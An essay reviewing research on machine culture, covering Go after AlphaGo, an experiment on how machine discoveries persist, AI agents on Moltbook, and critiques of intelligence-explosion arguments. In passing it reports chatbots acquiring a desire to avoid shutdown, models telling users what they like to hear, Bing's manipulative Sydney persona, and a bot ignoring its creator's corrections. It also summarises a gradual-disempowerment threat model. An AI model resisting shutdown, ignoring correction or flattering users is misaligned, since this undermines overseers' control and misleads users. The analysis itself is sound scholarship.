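In the calculations with Henrich's equation, machines learned and taught much as people do. Machines already take part in cultural evolution, but mostly in ways unlike a pupil copying an expert. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines its title term as culture that machines generate or mediate, and argues that intelligent machines change variation, transmission and selection all at once. Europe went through a large change in each of these between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press widened the transmission of ideas, and selection shifted as Renaissance artists and scholars turned back to classical models. Brinkmann and colleagues expect culture to change faster when such shifts coincide. They call their specific conjectures tentative, and the three processes do not all work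 in the same direction.

### How machines add variation

Machines can find new traits by searching on a scale no person could match. Thomas Edison tested more than 6,000 materials for the filament of his light bulb. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. People have so little time to experiment that they mostly start from what earlier generations worked out, which limits where they look. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games, rediscovered strategies people already knew and then found better ones. Like progress in AI research, this method depends on quick feedback, which the rules of Go provide.

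Language models and image generators mostly recombine existing culture. When a user asked the image generator DALL·E for an avocado-shaped armchair, it merged the two objects into a plausible piece of furniture. A language model can also connect communities that rarely read one another's work, because its training text covers many languages and scientific fields. Researchers still disagree about whether such models can produce anything worthwhile outside the human culture they learned from. Brinkmann and colleagues mention one program designed to avoid every established artistic movement, and evaluators rated its pictures as more creative than prestigious contemporary art.

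Even crude variation can be useful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped groups of people coordinate.

All of this speeds up cultural change by increasing the supply of new traits. Whether it also increases variety depends partly on how many different machines people use.

### Go after AlphaGo

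Go provides unusually good evidence of people learning from a machine's discoveries. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge of the board than tradition recommended so early in a game. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. The program had trained first on human games and then against itself, and its unusual style probably came from self-play.

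To find out whether human play changed afterwards, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first sixty moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI. For every position, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the probability of winning after that move and after the human one. The quality of the human move was then

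quality = 100% − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the human move)

Quality improved very little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, which surprised Shin and colleagues, and then rose sharply.

They measured novelty by finding the first move at which a game departed from every earlier game in the records. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that departed at move 10 scored 50, and an earlier departure meant a higher score. Scores jumped after the superhuman programs arrived, although they should fall over time because each year adds games that later players may repeat.

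Shin and colleagues also compared the quality of these novel moves with that of all other moves, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of win probability, relative to other moves played before the programs arrived.

| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First move to depart from earlier games | −0.61 | +0.50 |
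| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A move that broke with tradition used to lower a player's win probability by about 0.61 percentage points more than an ordinary move did, and afterwards by only 0.09 points more. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so a player who gained 0.6 points on every move would gain about 18 percentage points in win probability by move 60.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed these, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves also improved in positions that players were unlikely to have memorised, since by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game in the records. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move that KataGo would not have made. Shin and colleagues then added 600,000 moves from a program's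 games to the records and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a sequence copied from those games would not count as novel. Novelty still jumped as it had without the added moves.

These tests make it unlikely that rote copying explains the whole change. They cannot exclude looser copying, in which a player picks up a general preference from a program and applies it where KataGo would play differently. That would still be learning from a machine, and probably a more useful kind. A larger weakness is the lack of a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so the case for AI as the cause rests mainly on timing. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the better play or only accompanied it.

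If AI was the cause, a machine's discoveries changed a very old human skill within a few years. There is no sign that they reduced the variety of play, but the novelty score compares each game only with past games, so players could all be moving away from tradition in similar directions.

### How machines change transmission

Writing reduced the information lost when people copy one another. Brinkmann and colleagues think chatbots could reduce it further, because they store knowledge like a book but can also answer questions like a teacher. Researchers have already used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. Better preservation slows cultural change, because skills and customs that would have drifted or vanished stay as they were. But new skills also spread faster when learners can ask a machine instead of having to find an expert.

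Chatbots could reduce cultural variety by weakening small cultures. They perform badly in languages with little training text, so people who use them to correct their writing may lose features that distinguish their community. Models also reproduce associations from their training text, such as the assumption that nurses are women, and biases tend to grow stronger as people and machines repeat them. But machines have different biases from people, so a society of both might preserve ideas that people alone would lose, although this difference can also cause ideas to be lost when people and machines learn from each other.

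Machines may also change the form in which knowledge is passed on. People rely on theories partly because a short rule is easier to learn than a mass of observations, but a machine can use the observations directly. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than scientists had managed in decades of work. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that scientists might now concentrate on collecting data for such models and spend less effort on theories of how atoms interact. That could speed up discovery but leave less of the knowledge in a form people could teach.

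Recommender systems, which suggest products, posts or people to follow, change who learns from whom. If two people like the same films and music, and one also likes a certain book, the system may recommend the book to the other. A cultural trait can then pass between people who would never have met, which speeds up its spread. But recommendations can also reduce variety by concentrating attention on a few people. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that the "who to follow" feature on X (formerly Twitter) disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular.

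### How machines change selection

Ranking systems select culture by determining what people see first. Platforms usually design them to keep users engaged, which favours threatening or disgusting posts and posts that express moral outrage. People who notice this write more of them. Han and colleagues describe such systems as cultural gatekeepers and warn that this feedback loop could make culture more uniform. Ranking probably speeds up selection, since successful posts gain a larger audience almost immediately, but the evidence that it reduces variety is weaker. Brinkmann and colleagues note that researchers who once blamed algorithms for "filter bubbles" now give more weight to users' own choices. A platform could also design its ranking to favour diversity.

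People in turn select machines. When companies train chatbots with human feedback, people compare several answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This makes models more helpful but can also favour traits nobody intended. Brinkmann and colleagues cite chatbots that came to express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Customers also choose between models on price and usefulness. Their choices keep machine culture partly dependent on human taste, but may also favour models that tell people what they like to hear.

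Training on machine output can reduce variety even if nobody prefers the result. Suppose 1% of texts contain a rare idea, and a model trained on them produces it 10% less often than it appears there. If each new model trains only on the previous one's output, the idea's share falls to 0.35% after ten rounds and 0.12% after twenty. Researchers call this kind of narrowing model collapse. Fresh human writing can help prevent it, and Brinkmann and colleagues think machines might also find ways to preserve diversity without people.

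People sometimes select against machines because they are machines. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes Tom, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) that wrote Wikipedia articles until the site blocked it. According to a March 2026 post on the agent's blog, its edits cited verifiable sources, but the editors wanted to know whether a human was behind it. Similarly, people can find a machine's message more empathic than a human's, but they may value it less once they learn that a machine wrote it.

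Brinkmann and colleagues describe two opposite long-run dangers. A few dominant models could make culture more uniform, or personalised models could repeat each user's opinions until people no longer shared a view of the world. Their framework allows both outcomes, so it does not predict which will occur. It is more useful for deciding what to measure, such as how much the available models differ from one another.

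### An experiment on lasting machine discoveries

Professional Go players can still consult the programs, so their games cannot show whether a machine's discovery would survive without the machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated an AI's better but unintuitive solutions. Later learners did not adopt them, and the effect soon disappeared. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) then investigated when such a change would last.

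They proposed three conditions. The strategy must be hard for people to discover unaided, or the machine adds nothing. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. Its advantage must also be easy to recognise, so that learners choose to copy it. AlphaFold meets the first condition but not the second. Its success has not given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold, so it remains a tool. Chess comes closer, since grandmasters who studied only a few examples have applied some concepts that researchers extracted from an AI system.

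The experiment used a game in which players made ten moves through a network of 12 points and 30 links. Each link changed a player's score by between −50 and +400 points. Someone who always took the largest immediate gain could earn about 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. But the 400-point links lay behind losses, and a player who first accepted three losses of 50 could earn up to

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

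Players saw only the links leading from points they had already reached, and nobody played the same network twice, so they needed a general rule rather than a memorised route to do well repeatedly.

The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight first-generation players were machines and all later players were human. In the first five minutes, people in the first generation practised on six networks, while the machines trained on 1,000. Each later player saw the average scores of five randomly drawn members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of these might be machines, but not which. They watched their chosen teacher's solutions to four networks, repeated them and attempted the same networks on their own. They then solved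 four new networks, and the next generation could study these solutions.

In the all-human populations, only one of the 600 participants discovered the strategy of taking early losses, and four others learned it from that person. In every mixed population, at least one person in the generation after the machines learned it. Nine of the fifteen mixed populations still had it in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine play.

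Over the four later generations, people in the mixed populations scored an average of 309 points more than people in the all-human ones. The lead was 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines and 229 points (95% confidence interval 72 to 407) in the last. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players wrote that one should accept early losses, so many people had understood the rule behind the moves. In the all-human populations, hardly anyone wrote this outside the one group that had found the strategy.

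Brinkmann and colleagues traced who had learned from whom and found that every player in the last generation of the mixed populations descended from a machine. That includes players in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so the finding overstates how complete the machines' influence was. The lead was also shrinking, by about 17% a generation on the average figures, although the decline could have been much slower given the uncertainty. In Henrich's model, a community as small as eight people easily loses a difficult skill. Brinkmann and colleagues expect larger populations to preserve machine discoveries better.

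A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed the task to meet their own conditions. In pilot experiments, people discovered simpler strategies without help and could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The experiment shows that a machine can cause a lasting cultural change, but not how many real discoveries require a machine and are still easy enough for people to keep. Learners outside a laboratory also seldom see an exact score next to each possible teacher.

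Because the experiment kept the difficulty of the task fixed, Brinkmann and colleagues used a simulation to vary it. Simulated players could follow a random, a short-sighted or an optimal strategy, which earned averages of 600, 1,400 and 2,200 points. Simulated people discovered the optimal strategy at rates from 1 down to one in a million, and machines discovered it at a rate 1,000 times higher. Learners copied their teachers with a probability between 70% and 100%. Machines produced a lasting gain only if the strategy was hard for people to find, within reach of machines and not too difficult to copy.

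How learners chose their teachers mattered just as much. When they copied the highest scorer, populations that had started with machines could keep strategies that all-human populations failed to find, but when they copied someone at random, the machines made no lasting difference. A good discovery can therefore disappear because learners cannot tell who is doing well. This may be common where ranking systems direct people to whoever attracts the most attention, because attention is often a poor guide to skill.

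### Culture that no longer needs people

In the experiment, people had to pass the machines' strategy from one generation to the next. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen if people were no longer needed to pass on culture. It argues more generally that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover, as machines replaced them in one role after another.

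Their argument about culture begins with the fact that ideas and customs have always depended on human hosts. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful customs spread too, and many cruel ones lasted, but a custom that badly weakened its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. An ideology could not do unlimited harm to people and still survive, because it needed enough people to support it. If machines could create, spread and select culture by themselves, this limit would no longer apply. Selection might also begin to favour whatever is easy for machines to interpret and pass on, whether or not it benefits people.

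Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an early case of a cultural strain that persists partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people did much of the spreading because Sydney interested them, so the case is better evidence that machines can preserve a trait than that a trait can spread without human interest.

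The speed of machines would be a danger even if they served only human tastes. They could test huge numbers of stories, slogans and conspiracy theories and find the most addictive or divisive ones before people learned to resist them. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect later threats to be subtler and arrive faster.

A milder possibility is that human culture flourishes but loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. They do not consider this obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer what happened next. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and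 Evans (2026) also expect AI to introduce evolutionary dynamics that human culture has never had. They add that nobody can work out these effects from how well AI imitates people.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people might notice the change and act together to stop it. They reply that the usual means of resistance would come under the same pressure. A government could pass laws to protect human work, for example, but companies that profited from replacing people would spend money to influence both the law and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have more money to spend on further influence.

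This explains why resistance might fail but does not show that it must. Tobacco companies also had the money to influence politics and opinion, and many governments restricted smoking anyway. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that those governments needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that states funded by taxes on AI profits would not. Their argument about culture therefore depends heavily on their argument about the economy. While people still pay for the machines, few are likely to use them to run a culture that nobody wants. History cannot settle whether resistance would fail, because every culture so far has been carried by humans.

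### Culture among AI agents

In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to offer a first look at culture without human hosts. According to Lewis, it had 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments in its first twelve days. Earlier research used much smaller simulations, including one from 2023 with 25 agents in a virtual town.

Many of the agents used OpenClaw, a software framework that keeps an agent's character and memories in text files. The agent loads these files each time it wakes and can rewrite them. If it saves something from a post, the post can affect what it does later without any retraining, which makes social learning between agents possible. Lewis contrasts these agents with a bot Lewis created in July 2024 on Butterflies, an earlier social network for AI characters. Lewis designed the bot to apply existentialism to itself, but within hours it was playing a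 malevolent AI from science fiction and ignoring both Lewis's corrections and other bots' replies.

Screenshots from Moltbook soon led to headlines about conscious machines. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the main case against taking the screenshots at face value, explains that anyone with an API key, a code that gives software access to a service, could post in the name of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. An analysis of the first three days concluded that the authorship of posts was "fundamentally ambiguous".

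This discredits some of the most famous posts, but those posts were a poor sample of the site. People chose which screenshots to share and had good reason to pick the strangest ones, which are also the ones a marketer would want to fake. The famous posts therefore don't show how much of the ordinary traffic came from people.

Lewis tries to get around the problem by using timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second, and argues that the machine signatures of three agents rule out a human controlling them. These agents used human traditions as engineering tools. Islamic scholars judge reports about the Prophet Muhammad partly by the chain of people who passed them on, and agents adapted this idea into a security check for new skills and stored memories. They also used the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose parts are all gradually replaced, to model how an agent continues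 from one instance to the next. One agent coined a pronoun, "rek~mi", for an "I" put together from a summary of an earlier self.

These are new combinations of old ideas, so they count as variation. But three agents are too few to show how common such behaviour was. Even if no person was at the keyboard, an agent's owner may have influenced it by writing the instructions that gave it its interests.

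There is also some evidence of selection. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites findings that agents shifted their posts towards patterns that earned upvotes. It also cites research where agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data, much as Lewis's existentialist bot had done. Upvotes could help a new trait spread, but this drift would tend to erase it by pulling agents back towards a common starting point.

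The common starting point also makes transmission hard to detect. Two agents running on the same language model may produce the same idea without either having learned it from the other. This can happen with people too. Guilbeault and colleagues cite experiments in which large groups that had no contact with each other invented surprisingly similar systems of categories. Agents might also behave alike because they belong to the same company. Han and colleagues say that most models of mixed societies ignore this possibility.

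To show that agents had learned from one another, researchers would have to trace a distinctive trait such as "rek~mi" from one agent's posts into other agents' memory files and later behaviour. Cumulative culture, by Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria, would also require that the trait improve what the agents do and that later agents improve on it again. Borrowed metaphors and a preference for upvotes are far from meeting these criteria.

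## The argument that AI is conceived too narrowly

Moltbook attracted attention partly because its agents looked like a society. Most predictions of an intelligence explosion concern a machine that outthinks everyone, and critics say this conceives of AI too narrowly. Some object to picturing AI as a single mind. Others object to placing every intelligence on one scale, with humans at a particular point. A third group thinks large AI models are not agents at all and work more like markets, bureaucracies or print. These objections are independent of one another, and none implies that cultural change would be slow.

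### Individual and collective intelligence

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, examined how researchers and companies define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Many definitions treat intelligence as a property of a single person or system. Benchmarks reinforce this habit, because most test a model working alone and credit the score to that model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a field trying to reproduce the intelligence of whole groups would plausibly have built very different systems, though they admit these are hard to imagine.

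One of their examples of collective intelligence comes from Bina Agarwal's study of community groups that managed woodland in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups admitted only one person per household, usually a man, or met when women were busy at home. Leaving women out made the groups less fair and less efficient. The groups lacked the experience of the women they had excluded, so having cleverer members would not have solved the problem.

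The objection points to a gap in Good's argument, which compares the machine with individual people. AI improves through the combined work of thousands of researchers, engineers and chip designers. Suppose 10,000 equally productive people work on a problem and are joined by a machine as productive as ten of them. The machine far outperforms any individual, but it raises total output by only 0.1%. Matching the group would take a thousand copies, which would have to divide the work without duplicating it. An intelligence explosion would then depend on how well many machines work together, and benchmarks that test one model at a time provide little evidence of that.

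### The ladder of intelligence

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against measuring intelligence on a single scale. He thinks people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius and then to a machine. But nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any person's ability, but it does poorly at many other kinds of thinking. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) add in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that even "human scale" is unclear, because human intelligence is already a property of groups.

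A ranking that combines several abilities depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a machine scores 9 for memory and 2 for negotiation, while a person scores 3 and 7. With equal weights, the machine averages 5.5 and the person 5. If negotiation counts double, the person averages about 5.7 and the machine about 4.3. So it makes little sense to say that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person. But Good's definition doesn't need an overall score, because his machine outdoes people at every intellectual activity and so ranks first whatever the weights.

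Kelly doubts that anyone could build a machine that is superhuman at everything, because engineers have to make trade-offs. Machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. That is true, but the industrial revolution changed how people lived without an all-purpose machine, so another cultural transition might not need one either. Kelly expects AI to change the world more than any earlier invention did, but he objects to the idea that one superhuman system would do it almost instantly.

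The trade-off between breadth and skill has also been much less severe than Kelly suggested. He thought a mind designed to do everything would do none of it very well, but developers have since built single language models that translate, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. He was right that their abilities are uneven.

Kelly also claimed in his essay that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, not its performance. Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so exponential growth in computation adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion. Researchers now have more ways to measure performance, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that index puts every model on the kind of single scale Kelly objected to.

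Psychologists have had a similar dispute about g, the factor they use to describe how people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that this pattern is consistent with one underlying cause but does not rule out others. AI benchmark scores could rise together because developers improve many skills at once. An index could still help predict the pace of AI research, since the research equation depends on how productive machines are at research, not on whether they have a single quantity called intelligence. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that researchers might one day discover a universal measure.

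### Models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, object to treating large models as agents. They regard the models behind chatbots and image generators as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. One of them, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), explains that culture always passes between minds in some external form, such as speech, diagrams or demonstrations. A cultural technology changes that process, as writing and printing did. A steam engine can have large effects on culture without being a cultural technology.

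The comparison with markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A baker who sees the price of wheat rise can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a war. The price leaves out most of what happened but keeps enough for people to coordinate. Government statistics and bureaucratic categories also leave out detail to make a complicated society manageable. A language model does something similar with text. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a job application, the answer draws on letters by earlier applicants and on the judgments of people who rated the model's output.

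These simplifications can be dangerous. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the crisis of 2008. Language models similarly tend to be least accurate about rare or new situations, which is another reason heavy use of them could make culture more uniform. But developers could build groups of models that represent different perspectives and have them debate one another, which might help people find connections that no individual had noticed.

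Farrell and colleagues do not expect AI's effects to be small. Print, markets and bureaucracies were both causes and effects of the social transformations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* goes further and dates the singularity to the Industrial Revolution, treating AI as a later stage of the same upheaval. On this view, the outcome depends heavily on institutions. Societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to markets with deposit insurance and financial regulators. People had to campaign for these measures and keep revising them, which suggests that society could take much longer to adjust to AI than developers take to release a model.

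The comparison works fairly well for a chatbot that rearranges human writing, but it is less convincing for systems that learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. By Anthropic's own rating, its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research work, which a library catalogue could not do. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle. In 2025, however, they considered such systems very far from human abilities and denied that more data and computing power would turn large models into agents.

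A social technology can also act. A company consists of rules, records and people, yet it can sign contracts and pursue aims that no single employee chose. Guilbeault and colleagues take a similar position on AI models, accepting that a model is a cultural and social technology but also calling it "a new actor" in culture. They acknowledge the tension between using AI to predict culture and treating its arrival as an event that changes culture. Their position seems better than the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay that seeing large models as future agents is a category error, because a model can be a record of human culture and also do things that change it.

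### Levy's argument from cumulative culture

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) gives a different reason to doubt that a more intelligent machine would dominate people. He thinks humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, and that individual intelligence, though necessary, is much less impressive than people tend to assume.

His evidence includes expeditions that failed although their members were intelligent and well prepared. In 1846, two British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island. Their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but every member of the crew died in a place that the Netsilik Inuit regarded as rich in resources. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there about fifty years later because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed. In Australia in 1861, members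 of the Burke and Wills expedition saw Aboriginal people grind the seeds of the nardoo plant and copied them, but did not know that they had to roast the seed cases first. The food satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

Levy also cites an experiment in which researchers demonstrated how to pull sweets closer with a rake. They held it with the prongs down, so many sweets slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used its flat side, but children copied the inefficient method. Levy infers that humans evolved a strong tendency to imitate because learning local methods usually worked better than inventing new ones.

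A weakness in individual reasoning can even help a group. Scientists tend to look for evidence for their own theories and against their rivals', so in a group with varied opinions, every theory has both defenders and critics. Levy suggests that designing this bias out of machines might remove something useful.

Levy wrote before language models became widely used, but he considered machines that had absorbed digitised human culture. He thought this would make further cultural development unnecessary only if the world stopped changing, because otherwise the machines would need new knowledge. That reply is weaker now that developers regularly train models on newer text and many models can search the web. A traveller can also learn to roast nardoo from a model trained on text about it. Levy's argument works best against a machine with enormous processing power and no human culture, which does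 not describe today's language models. AlphaGo Zero is closer to such a machine, yet it surpassed human players. But Go gives quick feedback, whereas a mistake with food may not show for weeks.

The argument still has some force where people have never written their skills down. The expedition members watched people preparing nardoo and still missed a step, and a written account could omit the same step. Levy notes that if some practical knowledge can't be expressed as facts, reading won't give machines all of human culture.

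Levy also accepts that machines could develop a cumulative culture and use it to surpass present human abilities. He remains optimistic because people could adopt the machines' inventions, and because machines would benefit from people with different opinions. That benefit would give machines a reason to preserve useful disagreement, but not necessarily to look after everyone. Levy concedes that machines might be able to simulate the diversity they need.

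### Many interacting intelligences

Levy treats people and machines as separate groups that might find each other useful. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) instead describes one society that contains both. Its agents are people, companies, self-driving cars and anything else with some autonomy, intention and identity. Veitas and Weinbaum think interactions among the agents shape the society much more than any one agent's characteristics do.

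In Veitas and Weinbaum's theory, intelligence grows because agents who understand their surroundings better can change them more, which creates problems that require still better understanding. Farming, for instance, made the food supply more reliable but also required people to forecast the weather, store goods and manage waste. Solving these problems produced new knowledge and more specialised work. Veitas and Weinbaum call this process intelligence expansion, a term they chose to cover gradual development as well as the sudden explosion that Good described.

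They also worry that society may change faster than people can understand it, which would make it harder to make good decisions and maintain stability. They propose a world where agents with many different views exchange ideas and form temporary alliances instead of relying on fixed hierarchies such as nation states. This depends on enough future abundance that agents no longer have to compete for the means to survive. They offer it more as a vision of a good future than as a forecast, and neither a fast nor a slow transition would count against it, because intelligence expansion can happen at any speed.

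The plural account makes the stronger claim that a transition would come from many interacting humans and machines, not from one superior mind. Evans and colleagues call the picture of a single ascending mind "almost certainly wrong" if AI follows the path of earlier major evolutionary transitions. In several of the transitions that Szathmáry and Maynard Smith described, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Single cells became parts of animals and plants, and some solitary insects became members of colonies. The larger units could divide labour in ways their parts could not alone.

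Evans and colleagues see a similar pattern in the history of intelligence. They think each earlier leap created a new social unit instead of a better individual brain. Language let knowledge accumulate without each person having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy his records helped run.

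Their earliest example, that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, fits this pattern poorly. According to the social brain hypothesis, which they cite, primates evolved larger brains to cope with social life, so individual brains improved along with social organisation. The analogy with biology is also loose. A liver cell cannot leave the body and reproduce elsewhere, but a scribe could leave his job and raise a family. Parts that can reproduce only together have a strong shared interest in the survival of the whole, while people, companies and AI agents may not.

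Evans and colleagues imagine a future in which eight billion people interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent facing a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Keeping such a society safe would require institutions as well as well-behaved individual agents. A court works because people know what a judge and a lawyer must do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a government's AI might inspect a company's hiring system for unfair effects. The account is difficult to test as a prediction because Evans and colleagues do not estimate how quickly any of this would happen, and they claim that the intelligence explosion is already here.

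### The societies-of-thought study

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment with AI models that reason before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the text these models write while reasoning resembles a conversation between people with different views. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both papers, so the study is not independent support for their theory.

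Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with chat models built from the same underlying models. They collected answers to 8,262 problems in subjects including logic, mathematics and science. They then used another AI model to look for conversational behaviour in the text, such as asking and answering questions, changing viewpoint, disagreeing and reconciling different ideas.

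DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of its chat counterpart, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. Kim and colleagues controlled for the length of the text, so longer output alone does not explain the differences. The AI judge also found more varied personalities and expertise in the reasoning models' text. In one writing task it identified seven perspectives, including one that proposed new phrases and one that objected when those phrases changed the meaning.

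Kim and colleagues checked the judge by giving it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Those debates had several speakers, so the check cannot show whether the judge would also find several voices in the notes of one person who kept changing their mind.

To find out whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle required the model to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, it could make 32 as follows:

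(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The pattern affects performance, but its conversational nature may not be the reason. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random pattern of another kind. Surprise might help mainly by making the model check its work, which someone thinking alone can also do. Kim and colleagues found more checking and backtracking, but in their statistical model such strategies explain only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest could come from the exchange of views or from something they did not measure.

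They also trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and disagreements became more common, even though the training did not reward them directly. The model hardly became more likely to reconcile opposing ideas.

The best evidence that conversation itself helps comes from a comparison in which some models were first trained on dialogues and others on monologues, with the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of further training, the model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the arithmetic puzzles, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. In a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Training on dialogues also helped models learn a different task, recognising false political headlines. But a version of the first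 model without either kind of initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so training on dialogues may speed up learning without raising final ability.

Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. The experiments that changed conversational behaviour used small models and fairly simple tasks, and for the two large models the evidence is mainly statistical association. Kim and colleagues do not decide whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group.

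That distinction matters for the plural account because every voice comes from the same trained model. The results could equally mean that one system can gain some of the benefits of a group by arguing with itself. If so, machines would need human disagreement less than Levy hopes. However, the voices might all miss the same errors, which a real group of people or differently trained models could correct.

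### Replies

Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that their theory is broader than the one the critics attack. Good's definition sets a standard of performance and doesn't require the machine to have a single mind, so thousands of cooperating programs could meet it. Kelly uses a graph by Nick Bostrom as an example of the ladder of intelligence, but Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also allows for collective superintelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that Bostrom includes the combined ability of all humanity among his standards of comparison and treats companies, teams and academic communities as ways to increase intelligence.

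Kurzweil is also a complicated example. Evans and colleagues cite his 2005 book for the idea of a single titanic mind, but Levy reads the same book as predicting that human and machine intelligence would develop together. The critics' argument is better supported by present practice, since most benchmarks test one model at a time.

A plural transition could also be just as fast. The research equation uses total research effort, whether it comes from one large system or a million small ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse based their forecast on growth in the number of AI systems, so the rapid century of progress they forecast is already largely plural. Good cooperation could speed up progress further. If the equation's exponent for extra effort, λ, is 0.6, a thousandfold increase in effort makes research about 63 times faster at a given level of technology. If better division of labour raised λ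 to 0.8, research would be about 250 times faster.

The plural account gives a reason to expect slower change mainly where people are still needed. Evans and colleagues want humans to take part in the institutions that govern agents. If people have to approve decisions, settle disputes and choose aims, parts of the process can move only as fast as they do, however fast the agents work. But having many agents does not guarantee that people will keep these roles. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also happen through many systems rather than one.

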